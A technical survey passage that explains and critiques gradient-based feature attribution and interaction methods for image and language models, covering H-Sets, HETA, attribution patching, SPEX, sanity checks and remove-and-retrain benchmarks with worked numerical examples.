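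In their journal version, Janizek and colleagues reply that ArchAttribute doesn't measure interactions. If a group doesn't interact with the other features, its contribution is the same whatever values those features have, so ArchAttribute equals the Shapley value of the group treated as one player. For example, the contribution of the pair in x1 + x2 at (1, 1) is 2, although x1 and x2 don't interact.

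Both sides are right about their own quantities, and Janizek and colleagues accept that both can be useful. But they also describe the cross-terms as the amount two features together add to the output, which encourages the misreading that Tsang and colleagues object to.

The experiments for Archipelago need cautious interpretation. ArchDetect identified interacting pairs with an AUROC of 1.0 on each of four simulated functions of 40 features. The Shapley interaction index also scored 1.0 on a sum of products, but only 0.50 to 0.51 on the other three functions, which test whether a set of features all have particular values. These three suit the two settings of the other features that ArchDetect uses, whereas a random setting almost never reveals a pair's effect when 20 features must all match. Tsang and colleagues also judge explanations partly by whether they agree with human labels, which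 favours plausible explanations even if the model works in some other way.

### H-Sets: groups of pixels

H-Sets, by Mehrotra and colleagues, also separates finding groups from scoring them, but it works with individual pixels and uses gradients for both stages:

1. An image-segmentation model divides the picture into regions.
2. In a region, H-Sets picks the pixel value with the highest Integrated Gradients score as a seed.
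3. It computes the seed's row of the Hessian and adds every feature whose mixed derivative with the seed is above 0.5.
4. It repeats step 3 from the newly added features until the set reaches a limit, which is 2,000 features for ordinary photographs.
5. It builds five such sets and gives each a score.

Using single rows avoids computing the full Hessian. However, H-Sets applies its threshold to the signed value, so it ignores negative interactions. It would never pair the two features of XOR, whose mixed derivative is −2. Merging pairs also doesn't establish that a larger group interacts. H-Sets would put all three features of x1·x2 + x2·x3 in one set, although the function has no three-way interaction.

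The scoring stage adapts Integrated Directional Gradients, a method that Sikdar and colleagues developed for text. For a subset T of the set, it takes the direction from the baseline to the input along the features in T and scales it to length 1. If â_T is this direction, the subset's score is

D(T) = ∫₀¹ |∇f(x' + α·(x − x')) · â_T| dα

This is the average steepness of the model in that direction, regardless of sign. The score of the whole set is the sum of D(T) over randomly chosen subsets T. Mehrotra and colleagues describe this sum as an estimate of the Harsanyi dividend, game theory's equivalent of a synergy. But the sum doesn't subtract the effects of smaller groups, as a dividend does, so it mixes separate and joint effects.

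They also claim a form of completeness. The scores of all sets should add up to at most f(x) − f(x'), with equality if the sampled subsets cover the whole difference between the input and the baseline. The claim is false, as three small examples show. Each has a mixed derivative of 1, a baseline of zeros and one set containing both features, with every non-empty subset counted once:

| Function | Input | Change in output | Score of the set |
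|---|---|---|---|
| x1·x2 | (1, 1) | 1 | 1.71 |
| x1·x2 − x1 − x2 | (1, 1) | −1 | 1.71 |
| x1·x2 | (3, 3) | 9 | 5.12 |

The first two scores exceed the supposed maximum. In the second case, no unsigned score could satisfy the claim, since a sum of absolute values can't be negative. In the third, the score falls short even though the subsets cover the whole difference, because scaling each direction to length 1 discards how far the features move. The proof doesn't account for either problem. The pseudocode leaves out the absolute value, but the first and third examples would still fail. The score also grows with the number of subsets sampled, because the formula adds their scores instead of averaging them.

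H-Sets scores can therefore rank parts of an image, but they do not divide up the prediction. Mehrotra and colleagues tested the ranking on four networks and two collections of photographs, one of general objects and one of birds. They replaced the highest-scoring pixels with values estimated from the surrounding pixels and measured how much the network's accuracy fell. H-Sets did best in all eight comparisons, but led the next method by only 0.01 to 0.05. On three of the four networks for birds, the runner-up was Integrated Gradients, which doesn't look for interactions. H-Sets took 16 to 46 seconds per image, while Integrated Gradients took less than 0.3 seconds.

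Their further experiments suggest that the choice of seeds matters more than the interactions. Starting from random pixels in each region reduced one network's score on birds from 0.65 to 0.50. On another network, the score stayed between 0.37 and 0.41 when the interaction threshold was changed from 0.1 to 0.8. Sets of 250 features scored 0.42 on that network, compared with 0.37 for sets of 2,000. None of these experiments replaced the Hessian with a simpler rule, such as adding the pixels nearest to the seed, so they don't show how much the second derivatives contribute.

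## Gradients and interactions in language models

A language model takes tokens (words or pieces of words) as input. A token can't be changed by a small amount, so the output has no gradient with respect to it. But the model first replaces each token with an embedding, a list of hundreds or thousands of learned numbers. The output is a differentiable function of these numbers, so gradient methods for text differentiate with respect to the embeddings.

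### From a vector to one score per token

This gives a separate slope for every entry of every embedding, while a user usually wants one score per token. One option is the length of the token's gradient vector. Another is the dot product of the gradient and the embedding, which is gradient times input added up over the entries. The two can rank tokens differently:

| Token | Embedding | Gradient | Length of gradient | Dot product |
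|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, −2) | (3, 1) | 3.16 | 1 |
| B | (1, 1) | (1, 1) | 1.41 | 2 |

The length of the gradient with respect to a word's embedding measures how strongly the output responds to a small change to the embedding in the most effective direction. It has no sign, so it can't distinguish evidence for a prediction from evidence against it. The dot product of the gradient and the embedding has a sign, but it estimates the effect of replacing the embedding with a vector of zeros, which usually doesn't correspond to any word.

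Scoring a pair of tokens requires combining more derivatives than scoring a single token. DistilBERT, a small language model, has embeddings with 768 entries, so each pair of tokens has 768², or 589,824, mixed derivatives. Integrated Hessians computes a score for each pair of entries, and the user adds up these scores. The input Hessian also contains a block of second derivatives for each token with itself, which describes how the entries of that token's embedding act together but not how the token interacts with others.

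### Paths between words

With text, the unusual inputs on the path of Integrated Gradients are points between embeddings, which do not correspond to any word.

Sanyal and Ren (2021), in *Discretized Integrated Gradients for Explaining Language Models*, let the path bend so that it can pass close to real words. The score for each embedding entry is still the sum of slopes multiplied by the distance moved, but the steps no longer have to be equal or lie on a line. Each entry only has to move from its baseline value to its final value without turning back. For example, a path from (0, 0) to (4, 2) can include a word at (3, 1) but not one at (3, 2.5), because the second entry would exceed its final value of 2.

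In hundreds of dimensions, very few words are likely to meet this condition in every entry. *Uniform Discretized Integrated Gradients* (2024) marks evenly spaced points on the straight line, finds similar words near each one, giving priority to those that need little shifting, and shifts the entries that violate the condition. The shifted points are closer to real words than the points on the line are, but they are still not words. Larger or less even steps can also make the sum a poorer approximation of the integral, so the scores may no longer add up to the change in output.

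Even if every point were a real word, all the words in the sentence would change together, so the sentences in between could still be nonsense. *Sequential Integrated Gradients* (2023) therefore varies one word while keeping the others fixed. For the baseline, it suggests the mask token, a placeholder that some language models learn to fill in during training.

By completeness, the scores for one word's embedding entries now add up to the output for the full sentence minus the output with that word masked, so two model runs give the same total without any gradients. In the running example, with zero as the mask, this method gives the same scores as gradient times input, (2, 6, 6), so the product again counts twice. In the review with both "excellent" and "superb", either word is enough for a positive label, so both can score zero.

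### "Not bad" in two sentiment classifiers

Janizek and colleagues used Integrated Hessians to compare two classifiers of film reviews. One was DistilBERT, which they trained further on the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, a collection of labelled review sentences, and the other was a convolutional network trained from scratch. DistilBERT classified 91% of held-out reviews correctly, and the convolutional network 82%.

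For the sentence "this movie was not bad", DistilBERT predicted a positive label with 98.2% confidence, and the convolutional network predicted a negative one with 97.6%. The interaction scores suggest why. In DistilBERT, "not" and "bad" had a positive interaction, although "bad" counted as negative by itself. In the convolutional network, the main interactions, such as "movie" with "not" and "movie" with "bad", were negative.

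Another example contained the phrase "painfully funny". For DistilBERT, "painfully" had a negative attribution but a large positive interaction with "funny". A user who saw only the attributions would not know that the word strengthens the praise.

In a sentence with several negative adjectives describing a film, each adjective interacted negatively with "movie", but the adjectives interacted positively with one another. The positive scores reflect saturation, as with "bad" and "awful" in the discussion of Archipelago.

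These are single sentences chosen as illustrations, and Janizek and colleagues did not count how often either model handled negation correctly. DistilBERT also had the advantage of pre-training on a large amount of text, so the comparison doesn't show whether its ability to handle "not bad" comes from its architecture or its training.

A user can check such an interaction with a four-point difference. Suppose the logit for a positive review is 4 for the full sentence, −4 with "not" masked, −1 with "bad" masked and 0 with both masked. The difference is 4 − (−4) − (−1) + 0 = 9, a strong positive interaction.

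### Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution

Chatbots and other text generators predict one token at a time, so an explanation has to specify which predicted token it is about. Pramanik, Bastian and colleagues (2026), in *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)*, proposed a method for such models that combines three measurements for each input token i:

- The *gate* M_i estimates how much information flows from the token to the position of the prediction. It follows attention weights through the layers and takes into account the size of the vectors they carry. The gates of all tokens add up to 1.
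- The *curvature* S_i measures the size of the second derivatives of the target token's log-probability with respect to the token's embedding.
- The *information loss* I_i measures how much the predicted distribution changes when the token is masked, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two distributions.

The final score is M_i · (β·S_i + γ·I_i), with both weights set to 0.5 in the main experiments.

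Pramanik and colleagues' formula for the curvature term doesn't measure interactions between tokens, although they present the term as a way to capture interactions. The formula multiplies the Hessian by random vectors that are nonzero only for token i, then keeps only token i's part of the result. This leaves the token's own block of the Hessian and discards every mixed derivative with another token. If each feature in the running example is a token, the curvature is zero for all three, even though x2 and x3 interact. An appendix defines the term over whole rows of the Hessian, which would include other tokens, but neither the main formula nor the published algorithm does this.

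They also argue that second derivatives remain informative where gradients vanish. This is true at the bottom of a parabola, where x² has a slope of 0 and a second derivative of 2. It is not true of their own example, the softplus function log(1 + exp(z)) at very negative z. Its slope is s = 1/(1 + exp(−z)), and its second derivative is s·(1 − s), which is always smaller than the slope. At z = −10, both are about 0.000045, yet raising z to 2 increases the output from almost 0 to 2.13. In a second example, max(0, x1 + x2 − 2) at (0, 0), the gradient and the Hessian are both exactly zero. In both examples, the masking term could detect an influence that the curvature term could not.

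A theorem in the same appendix gives an upper bound on HETA's error, meant to show that HETA improves on simpler methods. The bound includes a subtracted term proportional to β, so the bound becomes negative when β is large enough. The error is an absolute value and cannot be negative, so the theorem can't be right as stated.

### How well HETA's results hold up

Pramanik and colleagues tested HETA on Qwen2.5, GPT-J, Phi-3 and Llama 3.1, which range from 3 to 70 billion parameters. For the largest model, they computed curvature only in the last six layers to save time.

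For one test, the researchers built 2,000 passages, each joining part of a story to a science text that answers a question. A good method should give high scores to the words that support the answer and low scores to the story. GPT-4o and GPT-5 marked the supporting words, and the researchers kept those that both models chose. Two human experts checked 200 passages and found that about 93% of the chosen words were correct and that the models had missed about 12% of the supporting words.

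The performance measure adds up the scores on the marked words and subtracts those on the story. The scores over each passage are supposed to be normalised to add up to 1 first, and HETA's scores are never negative, so the result should lie between −1 and 1. HETA's reported values are between 4.25 and 5.10, so either the normalisation or the formula must differ from the description. The ranking of methods could still be right if the same unexplained scaling applies to all of them, but the sizes of the gaps have no clear meaning.

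HETA's lead also depends heavily on the test. The Soft-NC test perturbs the input according to the attribution scores and measures the shift in the output. With GPT-J, on texts that separate related words with distracting sentences, HETA scored 10.3 on this test and Integrated Gradients scored 1.87. A simpler test deletes the highest-scoring tokens first. With the same model and texts, HETA scored 0.60 on that test, a competing method called GiLOT scored 0.59, and Integrated Gradients scored 0.52. The standard deviation between runs was up to 0.04, so HETA and GiLOT are practically tied.

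The curvature term seems to help, though less than masking or the gate. In a test that moved supporting evidence into a misleading context, the full method ranked a piece of the evidence among its top five tokens in 86% of cases. This fell to 77% without curvature, 73% without masking and 70% without the gate. Replacing the Hessian with squared gradients cut the running time from 455 to 240 seconds per 1,000 examples and lowered the score on a deletion test from 0.61 to 0.52. So curvature may carry useful information about a token's importance, but that information can't be about which tokens act together.

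### Gradients on internal activations

Activation patching tests which internal parts of a language model produce an answer. For example, a researcher runs the model on "The capital of France is" and "The capital of Italy is", then repeats the first run with one activation, such as the output of one attention head, replaced by its value from the second run. If the logit for "Paris" falls, that activation contributed to the answer.

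Each activation needs its own run. A model with 32 layers of 32 heads has 51,200 head outputs for a prompt of 50 tokens. Attribution patching, which Neel Nanda described in *Attribution Patching* (2023), replaces these runs with an estimate:

effect ≈ (a_new − a_old) · ∂f/∂a

Here a is the activation, and the gradient comes from the original run. Two forward passes and one backward pass give the estimate for every activation at once. This is gradient times input with a baseline, applied to activations inside the network.

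The estimate is accurate when the output is nearly linear between the two values. In the running example, it gives the exact effect of setting x2 or x3 alone to 0, but adding the two estimates counts their interaction twice.

Saturation causes larger errors, and attention saturates easily because its weights come from a softmax. Suppose a head attends to two tokens and the first scores 10 higher than the second, which gives the first a weight of 0.99995. If patching reverses the difference to −10, the weight falls to almost 0, but the gradient predicts a fall of only 0.0009.

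Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) introduced a variant called AtP* to correct this and one other problem. AtP* recomputes the attention weights exactly when the change is to queries or keys, the vectors that determine attention, and uses the gradient only for the later steps. The other problem is cancellation. An activation may raise the output directly by 5 and lower it by 4 through later layers, for a total effect of 1. If the gradient overestimates the reduction as 5, the estimated total is 0 and the researcher overlooks the activation. AtP* repeats the backward pass while blocking the gradient through one layer at a time, then averages the absolute values of the estimates, so the two effects are less likely to cancel in every estimate.

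Another remedy is to average gradients over several points between the two prompts, as Integrated Gradients does. In *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024) used this method to find circuits, the sets of connections that carry out a task. Their circuits reproduced the model's behaviour better than those from plain attribution patching, though the method needs more computation as the number of points grows. In *MIB*, a 2025 benchmark of interpretability methods, Mueller, Geiger and colleagues found attribution-based methods among the best at locating circuits, so the approximation is often good enough for that purpose.

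Some researchers measure interactions between internal features without gradients. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) uses a crosscoder, an auxiliary network that describes the activations of several layers as combinations of a few features. For each neuron, it finds the feature with the strongest input and counts the inputs from all other features as interactions. In a small story-writing model, the strongest feature supplied on average 30% of a neuron's input. Training the crosscoder with a penalty on the other features' inputs raised this share to 60%, and the crosscoder still reconstructed the activations almost as accurately. The measure is an upper limit on the error from treating features separately, so it can be large even when features don't interact, for example when a ReLU neuron stays active and just adds its inputs.

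### Do gradients predict interventions?

Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, argue that users should not rely on gradients computed after training. A gradient describes the effect of a tiny change, while people usually want to know what happens if a word is removed. The gradient predicts the effect of removing a word only if the model is close to linear over the whole change. Ordinary training does nothing to ensure this, and they add that a user may be unable to tell whether a given model meets the condition.

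They propose two requirements for a faithful explanation. *Agreement* means that the scores predict the effect of an intervention to within a stated tolerance. *Validity* means that training prepared the model for the altered input. Gradients can fail the agreement requirement, and masking a word can fail the validity requirement if the model never saw masked text in training. Their company, Guide Labs, trains its own language model, Steerling-8B, to fill in masked tokens, so masking a word gives the model a kind of input it was trained on. They therefore stand to benefit from the conclusion, and their argument shows only that gradients are not guaranteed to be faithful.

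Users can test agreement, at least on a sample, by making the intervention and comparing the result with the gradient's prediction. Pramanik and colleagues did something similar on 2,000 examples. They patched the contributions of individual tokens to the predicted position, recorded how far the log-probability of the correct token fell, and compared the ranking of these effects with each method's ranking of the tokens. A rank correlation of 1 would mean perfect agreement:

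| Method | GPT-J | Llama 3.1 |
|---|---|---|
| HETA | 0.78 | 0.75 |
| Ranking from separate interventions | 0.62 | 0.59 |
| HETA without the gate | 0.53 | 0.51 |
| Attention only | 0.49 | 0.47 |
| Token gradients | 0.41 | 0.40 |

Token gradients partly predicted the effects of the interventions, but less well than the other methods. About 35% of their ten highest-ranked tokens had almost no effect when patched, compared with 12–14% for HETA. The test may favour HETA, because its gate tracks the same flow of information into the predicted position that patching disrupts. Oddly, HETA's rankings also matched the interventions better than a ranking that itself came from interventions. The result for gradients is more believable, since it fits the errors that saturation and interactions would cause, but it comes from a single study and may depend on how the researchers reduced each gradient to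 one score.

### Searching for interactions by masking

A researcher interested in finite changes can measure interactions from them directly, but the number of combinations is an obstacle. Testing every pair of words in a 1,000-word text by four-point differences takes 500,501 model runs, and testing larger groups takes far more.

*SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) reduces this number by assuming that only a few interactions are large. The method masks many different sets of words and records the model's output for each. It then uses a form of Fourier transform to write the output as a sum of terms, one for each group of words, where each term changes sign whenever one word in its group is masked or restored. The masks are chosen in a structured way so that a decoding algorithm from communications engineering can find the few large terms without testing every group. The method works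 for inputs with about 1,000 parts, and on long texts it reconstructed the model's outputs up to 20% more accurately than methods that score each part separately.

In *ProxySPEX* (2025), Butler, Agarwal and colleagues add a second assumption, that when a large group of words interacts, its smaller subgroups usually do too. They fit decision trees to the model's outputs on masked inputs and read the interactions from the trees, which takes about a tenth as many model runs as SPEX. T-NID takes a similar shortcut by building triples only from strong pairs, and both methods can miss a group that interacts when its subgroups do not.

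The Fourier terms need careful interpretation. If masking a word sets its feature to zero, the product x2·x3 in the running example is 6 when both words are present and 0 otherwise. The pair's Fourier term then has a size of 1.5, as does the term for each word alone. The single-word terms appear because the transform averages over all maskings, and the other word is present in half of them. Multiplying the pair's term by 4 gives the four-point difference of 6.

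SPEX and ProxySPEX need only a model's outputs, so they work on commercial models whose gradients are not public. They also avoid the errors gradients can make because of saturation or because they are taken at embeddings that lie between words. Gradients are faster when the model is available, since one backward pass covers every token, whereas SPEX and ProxySPEX must run the model on many masked versions of each text. A sentence with half its words masked may also be unlike anything the model saw in training, in which case an interaction found by masking may reflect how the model handles damaged text rather than how it handled the original.

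## Do gradients point to the features a model uses?

A large input gradient on a feature shows that the output would respond to a small change in that feature. Users of saliency maps usually also assume that the model relied on the feature for its prediction. Except in hand-built networks such as those in *WOMBAT*, researchers can only test this indirectly, by scrambling the network, removing features, or creating data in which only a known part of each input is informative.

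### Randomising the network

If a saliency map explains what a network has learned, it should change when that learning is destroyed. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) used this idea to design two tests in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. In the first, they replaced the trained weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output down, and compared each new map with the original. In the second, they trained a network on shuffled labels until it had memorised more than 95% of them, then compared its maps with those of a network trained on the correct labels.

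The two tests used a photograph classifier and several small networks that classified images of digits and clothing. Maps from plain gradients and Grad-CAM changed substantially in both tests. Guided backpropagation produced almost the same map no matter how many layers had random weights.

For Integrated Gradients and gradient times input, the result depended on how the scores were compared. In one example, the shape of a bird was still visible after many layers had been randomized, and the ranking of pixels by absolute score stayed similar. But the signs changed so much that the rank correlation between signed scores fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomized.

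Both methods multiply a gradient by the input, or by its difference from a baseline, so the map depends partly on the image itself. If a linear model's two inputs are 10 and 0.1, gradient times input gives the first feature the larger absolute score unless the second feature's weight is over 100 times larger in magnitude, which rarely happens with random weights.

Plain gradients avoid this problem. In a linear model the gradient is the list of weights, so new weights give a new map. (The paper's formula for Integrated Gradients on a linear model has a stray factor of 1/2, which would violate completeness, but the argument doesn't depend on it.)

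A gradient map can resemble the image even when the network has learned nothing. Adebayo and colleagues analysed a network that applies one random 3-by-3 filter, passes the results through ReLU units and sums the outputs. The gradient for a pixel depends only on which of the nine units that cover it are active. In a uniform area, all nine are in the same state, so the gradient is constant. At an edge, the pattern of active units changes, and so does the gradient. The map therefore traces edges, which a viewer could easily mistake for evidence about the prediction.

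Passing these tests shows only that a map depends on the network, not that it highlights the right features. Failing them is not conclusive either. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the outcome of the weight test depends on the data. Its experiments used images containing two objects, with different networks trained to identify different ones. On these images, guided backpropagation highlighted the object that determined the label and gave a visibly different map for a random network, so it passed the test, as did the plain gradient. When a photograph contains only one object, a trained network and a random one may both produce maps that highlight it.

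### Deleting pixels and retraining

A deletion test replaces a map's highest-scoring pixels with a neutral value and measures how much the network's accuracy falls. But accuracy can also fall because the network wasn't trained on images with missing pixels. In *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) replaced a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet photographs with the average colour, and a network's accuracy fell from 76.68% to 0.5%. A new network trained on images altered in this way reached 63.53%. Most of the information was therefore still there, and the original network failed mainly because it had not been trained on such images.

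They therefore proposed remove-and-retrain:

1. Train a network and compute a map for every training and test image.
2. In each image, replace the highest-scoring 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of pixels with the average colour.
3. Train a new network from scratch on the altered images and measure its accuracy on the altered test images.

A greater fall in accuracy means that the map found more informative pixels. Hooker and colleagues trained five networks for each setting and included two controls that ignore the network, a random ranking and a simple edge filter. The table shows the accuracy in per cent after removing 90% of the pixels from photographs of birds and of food:

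| Ranking of pixels | Birdsnap | Food 101 |
|---|---|---|
| No pixels removed | 66.65 | 84.54 |
| Random | 38.12 | 68.37 |
| Edge filter | 44.33 | 69.58 |
| Plain gradient | 56.08 | 78.36 |
| Guided backpropagation | 59.76 | 75.69 |
| Integrated Gradients | 60.30 | 80.87 |
| SmoothGrad | 65.02 | 83.14 |
| SmoothGrad with squared gradients | 12.40 | 8.34 |
| VarGrad | 9.23 | 15.69 |

Removing random pixels lowered accuracy more than removing those with the highest gradients, and removing the pixels SmoothGrad ranked highest lowered it even less. This partly reflects how Hooker and colleagues ranked the pixels. They used signed scores, so a pixel with a strongly negative gradient counted as one of the least important. When they squared the scores, the plain gradient, guided backpropagation and Integrated Gradients all did slightly better than random. Saliency maps normally show absolute values,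 so this second result is fairer, though it is still weak.

A method can do very well on this benchmark without measuring how much each feature contributes to the output. VarGrad, one of the two successful methods, adds noise to the input, as SmoothGrad does, but reports the variance of the gradients instead of their mean. In the running example, the gradient is (2, x3, x2), so noise with standard deviation σ gives VarGrad scores of (0, σ², σ²). Although x1 contributes 2 to the output, it scores zero because the gradient with respect to x1 is constant. The other successful method averages the squared gradients. This average equals the squared mean plus the variance, so the two methods nearly agree when the mean is small, as it was for many images.

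### Why retraining can find other features

Remove-and-retrain measures how well a new network can learn from the remaining pixels, and that network may rely on different pixels than the original did. Suppose x1 and x2 are identical in every example and the original network uses only x1. A correct map gives x1 the whole score. After x1 is removed, the new network learns to use x2 and its accuracy doesn't fall, so the correct map fails the test.

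Hooker and colleagues argue that a fall in accuracy is good evidence that the removed pixels mattered. They acknowledge that if accuracy doesn't fall, the pixels may have been uninformative or others may have carried the same information. They remove pixels in several stages so that a sudden drop in accuracy is visible once all the redundant copies are gone.

They also showed why retraining is worth the effort, using a simulated data set in which only four of the 16 features were informative. They ranked the features in exactly the wrong order and removed them in that order. Accuracy fell quickly without retraining, as if the ranking were good, but with retraining it held steady until 75% of the features were gone and only the informative ones were left to remove.

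*On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) reports that the benchmark also favours blurry maps. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) illustrates the effect on CIFAR-10. Two methods with smooth maps did slightly better than InputIBA, but smoothing InputIBA's maps made its results similar to those of the other two methods. Smoothing adds no information about the network, so at least part of the difference came from the shape of the removed areas. In the same experiment, removing the top 70% of pixels chosen by Integrated Gradients did not lower accuracy.

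### Comparing the top pixels with the bottom pixels

Shah, Jain and Netrapalli (2021), in *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?*, tested the assumption more directly. If larger gradients mark more relevant pixels, a network should learn more from the pixels with the largest gradients than from those with the smallest. They ranked pixels by the absolute gradient of the predicted class's logit and created two versions of each data set. One kept only the top k% of each image's pixels, and the other kept only the bottom k%, with zeros elsewhere. They then trained new networks on each version:

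DiffROAR(k) = accuracy with the top k% − accuracy with the bottom k%

A positive value supports the assumption, a negative value contradicts it, and a random ranking gives zero on average.

The researchers compared networks with standard training and networks with adversarial training. In adversarial training, an algorithm looks for a small change to each training image that raises the loss as much as possible, and the network learns from the changed image. The change can be no larger than a limit ε.

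With standard training, the results varied across the four data sets:

- On SVHN, a collection of house numbers, a small fully connected network had positive values at every k below 100%.
- On Fashion-MNIST, the same type of network was no better than a random ranking at most values of k.
- On CIFAR-10 and on ImageNet-10, a version of ImageNet with ten broad classes, deep residual networks had negative values whenever k was below 40%. New networks learned more from the pixels with the smallest gradients.

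With adversarial training, the small networks had positive values at every k below 100%, and the residual networks also satisfied the assumption reasonably well. On SVHN at k = 10%, the values were roughly 10 to 30 percentage points higher than with standard training. A larger ε increased the values on all four data sets.

The findings did not depend on the architecture used for retraining or on whether the gradient was of the logit or the loss. On CIFAR-10, replacing pixels with noise instead of zeros gave the same result. Ranking by signed gradients failed even for the adversarially trained networks, which supports the view that the signs harmed the rankings in Hooker and colleagues' benchmark.

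Comparing the top-ranked features with the bottom-ranked ones is a fairer test than comparing them with random ones, because the same method selects both sets. But it still assumes that a retrained network uses the same features as the original. Shah and colleagues avoided this assumption by building data in which they knew where the relevant features were.

### BlockMNIST

Each BlockMNIST image consists of two 28 by 28 pixel blocks, one above the other. One block contains a handwritten 0 or 1, which determines the label. The other always contains the same kind of square pattern and is uninformative. The digit is at the top in half the images and at the bottom in the rest.

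Networks reached 99.99% accuracy on this task. Setting the whole uninformative block to zero changed almost none of their predictions, so they did not depend on its contents. Yet their gradients highlighted both blocks after standard training, and only the digit after adversarial training.

Shah and colleagues suspected that the position of the digit was responsible. Their explanation, which they called feature leakage, was that a gradient highlights places that are informative in other images as well as in the one being explained. They tested this with a version in which the digit is always at the top. The gradients of standard networks then highlighted the digit and not the other block, which is consistent with their explanation.

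A small function shows how this can happen. Suppose x1 and x2 measure the strength of a digit's strokes at the top and bottom of an image, and a network computes max(0, x1 + x2 − 0.5). In the data, one of them is always 1 and the other 0. At (1, 0) the gradient is (1, 1), although the digit is at the top. The gradient for x2 is correct, because adding strokes at the bottom would raise the output, but it would be a mistake to conclude that the network used the bottom of this image.

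Shah and colleagues accept that such sensitivity makes sense as a description of hypothetical changes, but they criticize its use in saliency maps, whose users want to know which parts of a particular image mattered. In leakage, the block has a large gradient even though deleting its contents doesn't change the prediction, which is the reverse of saturation.

### A proof for networks with one hidden layer

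Shah and colleagues also proved that leakage can occur in a simplified version of the data. Each input has d blocks. One block, chosen at random from the first half, contains the signal +u or −u, where u is a fixed vector and the sign is the label. All blocks contain a little random noise, and those in the second half contain only noise. An ideal explanation would highlight only the block with the signal.

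The argument has three steps:

1. They consider a ReLU network with one hidden layer that is infinitely wide, so that its output is an average over a distribution of units.
2. By a theorem of Chizat and Bach, if gradient descent on such a network converges, it ends at a max-margin classifier. This is a network that keeps even its least certain training example as far as possible on the correct side of the boundary, for weights of a fixed size.
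3. They show that there is a max-margin classifier whose gradient has the same positive length in every block of the first half and is exactly zero in the second half, for every input.

The gradient therefore separates blocks that can contain the signal from those that never do, but it can't identify which block contains the signal in a given input.

We can see why by comparing two designs. In the first, every hidden unit adds up all the blocks that may contain the signal, while in the second, each unit takes input from only one block. With five such blocks, each a single number, and no noise, the best version of the first design has a margin about 2.9 times as large as the best version of the second. Each unit in the first design helps with every example, rather than with only a fifth of them. But if a unit gives all five blocks the same weight, its output also has the same slope with respect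 to each block.

The theorem guarantees that such a classifier exists but not that training will find it, and real networks have finite width. Shah and colleagues therefore trained networks with 10,000 hidden units on data with ten single-number blocks. The networks classified every test example correctly, and their gradients were equally large for all five possible signal positions. After adversarial training, the gradients highlighted only the actual position.

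### Logit gradients and the density of the data

These results raise the question of why gradients often look meaningful. Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, point out that a model can classify well without meaningful-looking gradients, since adding the same function of the input to every logit changes the logits' gradients but not the probabilities. They suggest that logit gradients describe what typical images of a class look like, rather than how the network distinguishes between classes.

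Their argument treats a classifier as if it were also a model of the images. If we define the joint probability density of an image x and a class i as

p(x, i) = exp(S_i(x)) / Z

where S_i is the logit and Z is a constant that makes the total 1, then Bayes' rule gives the usual softmax formula for the probability of the class. If all classes are equally common, taking logarithms and differentiating gives

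∇ log p(x | i) = ∇S_i(x)

The logit gradient then points in the direction that makes an image more typical of class i under the network's implicit density. Srinivas and Fleuret hypothesize that gradients look structured when this implicit density resembles the real distribution of images.

To test it, they trained residual networks on CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes. Some networks had an extra training term, score matching, which pushes ∇S_i towards the gradient of the true log density. That gradient is unknown, but an identity due to Hyvärinen replaces it with quantities that depend only on the network:

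average of (Σ_j ∂²S_i/∂x_j² + ½ · |∇S_i|²)

Minimising the first part puts real images near peaks of the implicit density, and minimising the second makes the gradients small at those images. Computing all the second derivatives would be slow, so they estimated their sum from the average change in the logit when they added noise to the image. They used softplus units because a ReLU network's second derivatives are zero.

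For comparison, they trained one network with the opposite goal for the second derivatives and another with only a penalty on large gradients. To assess the implicit densities, they started from random inputs, followed each network's gradients to create images of a class, and measured how often an independent classifier recognised the class:

| Training | Accuracy on CIFAR-100 | Created images recognised |
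|---|---|---|
| Standard | 78.01% | 59.47% |
| Score matching | 72.20% | 72.75% |
| Opposite of score matching | 74.87% | 16.40% |
| Gradient penalty | 76.60% | 80.07% |

They then deleted the pixels with the smallest gradients, which should reduce accuracy only slightly if the gradients are good explanations. Accuracy fell least for the networks trained with score matching or the gradient penalty, and most for the one trained with the opposite goal. The saliency maps worsened in the same order, from clear shapes to noise.

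Networks with smaller gradients may tolerate deletions better, so a second test measured only the standard network's response and used the gradients of all four networks to choose which pixels to delete. The gradients from score matching and the gradient penalty identified the standard network's unimportant pixels better than its own gradients did. This supports the idea that readable gradients reflect the data. It also shows that a map can do well on this test without revealing anything peculiar to the network the user wants to explain, since these maps came from other networks.

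The experiment doesn't show that density is the cause. The gradient penalty produced recognisable images at least as well as score matching did, and score matching also penalises large gradients, so smoother logits might explain both results. The standard network also gave noisy images a higher density than real ones, so its implicit density described the data poorly.

Score matching lowered accuracy by 5.8 percentage points in the main experiment, but a search over its settings found better trade-offs. One network reached 75.37% accuracy, and the independent classifier recognised 85.64% of its images. Srinivas and Fleuret advise users to avoid logit gradients, or use them only with networks trained with score matching or a gradient penalty.

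### Readable gradients and robustness

Adversarially trained networks also tend to have gradients that resemble objects. Srinivas and Fleuret noted that several groups had observed this without explaining it, and conjectured that adversarial training and score matching have similar effects, since both often limit the size of the gradients. A year later, Shah and colleagues showed that the gradients of robust networks, besides being easier to read, are better at identifying informative pixels.

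The simplified data suggest one reason. Suppose that the signal is 1, there are five possible positions, and an attacker may change every number by up to 0.35, the limit Shah and colleagues used. The attacker can fool a network that adds up all five positions by lowering the sum from 1 to 1 − 5·0.35 = −0.75. A network that ignores values between −0.35 and 0.35 still detects the signal, which is at least 0.65. To resist the attack, the network must be insensitive to small changes in empty positions, which removes the leakage.

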